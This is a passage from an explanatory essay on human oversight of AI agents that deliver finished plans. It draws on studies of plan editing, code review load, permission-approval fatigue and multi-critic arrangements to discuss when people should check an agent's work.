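Where people do need a skill, they can practise it separately from their work with the aid. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was too risky. Goedecke imagines software engineers spending 20 percent of their time studying their code, much as doctors take courses. Separate practice avoids the loss of correct answers in the example, because mistakes in a simulator harm nobody. Someone still has to pay for the time, however.

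Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

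## AI assistants that hand over finished plans

Bainbridge's operators had to take over after an automated plant ran into trouble, whereas people who use AI agents often have to judge the machine's work before it starts. An AI agent is a program that can answer questions and also take actions, such as editing files or ordering a product from a website. Before acting, many agents write a finished plan that the user can approve, reject or edit.

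### A coding agent and the 1980s consultant

One such agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, which is used for programming. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks it to add bank transfer as a payment option. The agent reads the shop's code, proposes a series of changes and makes them once the owner approves. The table compares this arrangement with the five-step session that Woods described.

| Role | 1980s consultant program | Coding agent |
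|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | The user, within the one narrow problem the program covers | The user, in ordinary language |
| Gathers data | The user, by answering the program's questions | Mostly the agent, which reads files and runs tests |
| Generates options | The program | Mostly the agent, though the user can suggest an approach |
| Checks the solution | The user | The user, often with tests and automated reviewers |
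| Carries it out | The user | The agent |
| Answers for the result | The user | The user or the user's employer |

Much of Woods's analysis still applies to these assistants. The user gets a complete solution and has to judge it, often without understanding all of it. A developer who approves changes to 30 files may be in the same double bind, responsible for code he has never read.

However, the agent has taken over most of the data gathering, so a user who only approves its plans is now just a solution filter. This saves a lot of typing, but a user who typed in the facts at least knew them. The shop's owner may never learn that the code handles payments in two places and that the agent looked at only one. The agent also carries out the solution, so the user loses the chance to notice a problem while doing the work.

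In other ways the user has gained control, because he can question the plan, change a step or describe a different approach. He can also write his own plan and ask the same model to criticise it. ONCOCIN's developers had to write a new version of their program to change its role from planner to critic, whereas the two investment assistants ran on one language model with different instructions. Whether a coding agent is a prosthesis or an instrument therefore depends partly on how someone uses it.

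Users seem to make many of the important decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credit each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These figures depend on how the model assigns credit, and it is not obvious who made a decision when Claude proposes an approach and the user agrees.

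### Mistakes in a plan of twenty steps

Longer plans are harder to check. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance that the whole plan is flawless is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about one in three 20-step plans will contain a mistake. With 50 steps, only 36 percent of plans would be free of mistakes. For 95 percent of 20-step plans to be free of mistakes, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time.

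Now suppose the user checks every step and is as good as the "better filter" in the earlier illustration, rejecting 80 percent of wrong steps and 5 percent of right ones. An average plan has 0.4 wrong steps and 19.6 right ones, so he rejects about one right step per plan and catches a wrong one in about every third plan. If he replaces each rejected step with a correct one, 92 percent of the plans will be flawless. That is a large improvement, but it takes 20 careful checks per plan and three out of four of his objections are mistaken, so he may well stop objecting after a few weeks.

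Real mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the request may get every step wrong. If that happened in one plan out of 50 and the other 49 were perfect, each step would still be right 98 percent of the time, and 98 percent of whole plans would be right too. The user would then do better to check whether the agent understood the request than to check individual steps. Agents can also find some of their own mistakes by running tests. But steps that are each correct can still conflict, and a user who checks them one at a time may miss the conflict.

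### What happens when people can edit the plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. Their analysis covers 248 people, recruited through an online platform, who supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some participants could edit its plan before it started, some could correct each action as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

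| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
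| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks did. In the currency task, the agent could perform only one action per step, but its plan put two trades into one step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step. Few participants got the right result. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it made the results significantly worse. Correcting actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent had a good plan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

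Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed ones and about 13 percent of the sound ones, so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was sound. One participant wrote that the default plans "looked fine", and He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required.

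This result partly reflects how the researchers graded the plans. They counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, yet the agent working alone completed that task correctly 78 percent of the time. They counted trust in the trip plan as justified, although the agent alone succeeded only 6 percent of the time. Participants had to predict outcomes from plans that did not show how the agent would turn each step into an action, so even someone who judged the text perfectly would have predicted some outcomes badly.

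People who took part in planning or execution also found the work more demanding and felt less confident. The success rates are out of date because newer models make fewer such mistakes. The finding about trust may hold for longer, because newer models also write more convincing plans. But the participants were supervising an unfamiliar system for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and people who depend on the outcome might check more carefully.

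### Plans that people and agents build together

Participants in that experiment could not go back to the plan once the agent had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists that removes this restriction. The agent's plan appears in the document as a list of steps. The scientist can edit a step, run it again, correct its results or take it over, and can revise the rest of the plan after seeing what the early steps produced.

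Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on unfinished questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat assistant. They spent 34 percent of the session just reading the machine's output with Cocoa, against 54 percent with the chat assistant. Their ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly between the two tools, and they accepted most of the steps Cocoa's agent proposed.

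In the laboratory, most participants assigned every step to the agent, sometimes out of curiosity about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own work and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely, developing arguments and working out the main idea. One often kept the final step, which concerned what was new about the project, because he didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. These scientists used Cocoa as an instrument, since they decided which parts of the problem to keep. Feng and colleagues measured ratings and behaviour, so it is unknown whether the research was any better. The seven had also volunteered to continue, so they probably liked the tool more than most participants did.

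Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give two good reasons for the user and the agent to plan together before the agent starts. A misunderstanding is easier to correct then than after hours of work, and the user may know something useful, such as which website sells a certain laptop charger. Their agent, from Microsoft Research, shows an editable plan and waits for the user to accept it. It can also ask for help later.

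One test used a second language model to play the user on 162 difficult questions, to estimate how much a helpful user could add. The agent alone answered 30.3 percent correctly. With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question, it answered 51.9 percent correctly and asked for help in only 10 percent of the tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks, so some of the gain came from the simulated user answering for the agent. Few real users have such notes, so the result suggests what a very well-informed user could add with few interruptions.

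Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI. Most found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. The main complaint was that it was slow. One participant pointed out that an agent's choices are hard to verify when it filters a long list of options.

### Code review at one company

These trials were short, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at a software company where AI agents came to write most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and merging it makes the changes part of the product. Colleagues normally review the changes before they are merged, which adds a second check after the developer who directed the agent.

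| Measure | Before the goal (early 2025) | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The median reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments per month as before, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. So the extra work went mostly to automated reviewers and silent approvals.

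The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The company may have been reviewing too much. If an agent's routine changes are nearly always right, reviewers can skip many of them and concentrate on the risky ones. Alternatively, problems may have been building up unnoticed. A team reverses a change only after someone finds a fault in it, and people who read less code may find fewer faults. He, Agarwal and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets. The figures are good evidence that human review did not keep up with the agents, but they don't show how useful that review had been.

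### How often users approve and interrupt

Coding agents may also ask permission for single actions, such as deleting a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Nearly all of the requests may have been safe, so that figure alone is not evidence of carelessness.

A more informative test involved 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

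The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89 to about 90 percent. Woods hoped that a person and a machine would catch different mistakes, but here the testers caught few that the check missed.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A full comparison would also need to show how often people and the automated check block safe commands by mistake. Even so, the decline over a session is a strong argument against asking someone to approve every small action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

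Users treated whole plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39 percent of them. They may give plans more thought because plans come up less often and involve choices they care about. But a high rejection rate could just mean a low threshold for rejecting. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want a small revision, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they filter plans.

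People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). Some of this increase is expected, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt.

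People interrupted Claude most often to correct it or give it technical information it lacked (32 percent of cases). When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). Claude classified these reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that much of supervision consists of adding information and choosing a direction, which a pure solution filter does not do.

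### Separate planners, critics and choosers

A user with a single plan has nothing to compare it with unless he works out an alternative. Eric Drexler proposes a different arrangement, the open agency model, in *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*. It divides the work between several AI systems:

1. People give a goal to different generative models, which propose a variety of plans.
2. Other systems, independent of the planners, compare and criticise the plans. Most proposals go no further.
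3. People choose from the plans that remain.
4. Agents built for particular tasks carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
5. Independent systems monitor the work.

In the storm case, one model might look for the shortest safe route, and another for a route that would stay safe even if the forecast were wrong. One critic could check the fuel and another the distance from the storm. The crew might then see a northern and a southern route, with the critics' objections to each.

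A second critic helps much more if its misses are independent of the first's. If each critic misses 20 percent of bad plans, a bad plan gets past both 4 percent of the time when their misses are independent, and 20 percent of the time when they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Systems from different companies may also share blind spots if they learned from similar data, so their figure would probably fall in between.

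Drexler thinks people need to understand the proposals more than the process that produced them. That seems right for judging whether a plan is possible and what it would do. It is less satisfactory when the danger is that the planners overlooked something, because a clear plan can still leave out an important option.

It is debatable whether the person choosing in this arrangement is using an instrument or has only become a better-informed filter. The argument for the second view is that the machines generate all the alternatives and determine which ones the person sees. If every planner relies on the forecast, the crew will choose among routes that all depend on it. A critic's ranking may also determine the crew's choice in advance, since people tend to treat a comparison as a recommendation when one option looks better. Offering three options instead of one does not help much if the user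 always picks the top one.

The case for treating the machine as an instrument is that the person sets the goal and decides between outcomes that matter to him. When pilots disagreed about whether extra distance from a storm near Dallas was worth three minutes and a little fuel, more computing could not have settled the disagreement. A display of the options, with evidence for and against each, helps a pilot apply his own priorities and takes him far less time than inventing and testing every route himself.

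An AI assistant that hands over finished plans acts as a prosthesis for inventing them, but it can also be an instrument for choosing among them. To use it as an instrument, the person must be able to reject all the plans, change the goal or the limits, and ask for new ones. The plans must also differ in ways the person can judge. A crew can weigh fuel against distance from a storm, but a shop owner may have no basis for choosing between two database designs.

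### One plan presented two ways

Even a single agent can present its plan so that the user has more to work with. Suppose that the online shop needs to move its customer records, and a coding agent delivers this invented plan:

1. Copy the records to a new database.
2. Change the website's code to use the new database.
3. Run the tests.
4. Switch the live site over tonight.
5. Delete the old database.

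The steps are clear and in a sensible order, but the owner can do little except approve them. An instrument would present the same plan with the information the owner needs to question it.

| What the owner sees | The database move |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The agent has assumed that the site can be offline for ten minutes at most |
| Alternatives | Switch over tonight, which is quick but hard to reverse once new orders arrive, or run both databases for a week, which is easy to reverse but takes two more days of work |
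| Preconditions | A backup that works, although nobody has yet tried to restore the latest one |
| Side effects | The invoicing program reads the old database and will fail on the first of the month |
| Points to stop | Before the live site switches over, and before the agent deletes the old database |

The owner can now use what he knows about the business without needing to know how to copy a database. If a big sale starts tomorrow, he may prefer to run both databases for a week. If the site can be offline all Sunday, the agent's assumption is too strict and a simpler plan might work. The constraints come first in the table because a wrong assumption can undermine every later step, and because prompts about assumptions reduced overreliance the most in the earlier experiment on AI-generated plans.

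The assistant should stop for approval at only a few points, or its owner will soon approve them as automatically as the paid testers did. Magentic-UI chooses these points by whether the user could undo the action. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs approval for the first group but not the last, and a language model decides whether actions in the middle group need it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, so stopping only for those would rarely interrupt people. But this method misses cases where many small reversible changes add up to something very hard to undo.

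This presentation also depends on what the agent knows. If the agent had not noticed the invoicing program, that row of the table would have been empty, and the owner could have concluded that there were no side effects. An independent critic, or an employee who knows how the shop sends its invoices, might find the omission.

### When the finished plan is the better choice

The fuller presentation takes longer to review. Suppose the owner needs 2 minutes to approve the five steps and 12 minutes to work through the table, and the extra 10 minutes reduce the chance of a serious mistake from 5 to 2 percent. The extra time is worthwhile if a serious mistake would create more than 10 / 0.03, or about 333, minutes of work. Losing the customer records would create far more work than that. The finished plan is the better choice when the risk is something like a misplaced button on the website, which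 would take less time to fix.

A finished plan also makes sense when tests quickly reveal mistakes, as they did when R1 configured computers, or when the task is so routine that the alternatives are not worth discussing. The same is true when there is no time to discuss them, but the agent then has to be reliable enough to act without a careful check.

Users who know little about a subject seem to get the least out of agents, though they have the most to gain from a ready-made plan. Anthropic found clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions with novices and in 28 to 33 percent of sessions with users of intermediate skill or better. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but a language model judged both skill and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have seemed more skilled because their sessions went well. A novice may still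 need a finished plan, preferably with someone more knowledgeable to check it.

People should know how often an agent is wrong before they decide not to check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers checked drafts written by AI. When they believed that 3 percent of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers appear to have been simulated, so the result is only suggestive about people.

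Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average loss of 135 minutes, assuming each error wastes 600 minutes. The reviewers were able to find the mistakes, since they corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, but they had been given a reason not to look.

*Counting the Bandages* also offers a rule for when to stop checking. Let *q* be the highest error rate at which skipping the review is acceptable. Before skipping it, someone should check about 3/*q* pieces of work of the same kind and find no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, that many checks would all come back clean only about 5 percent of the time.

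For example, if a review takes ten minutes and always catches the error, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, then *q* is 10/600, or about 1.7 percent. The shop's owner would need about 180 clean checks before letting similar plans through unread. The count applies only to that kind of task, so 180 good changes to the website's layout would not justify letting a database deletion through unread. He would also have to restart the count after changing models, because the new model may make different mistakes.
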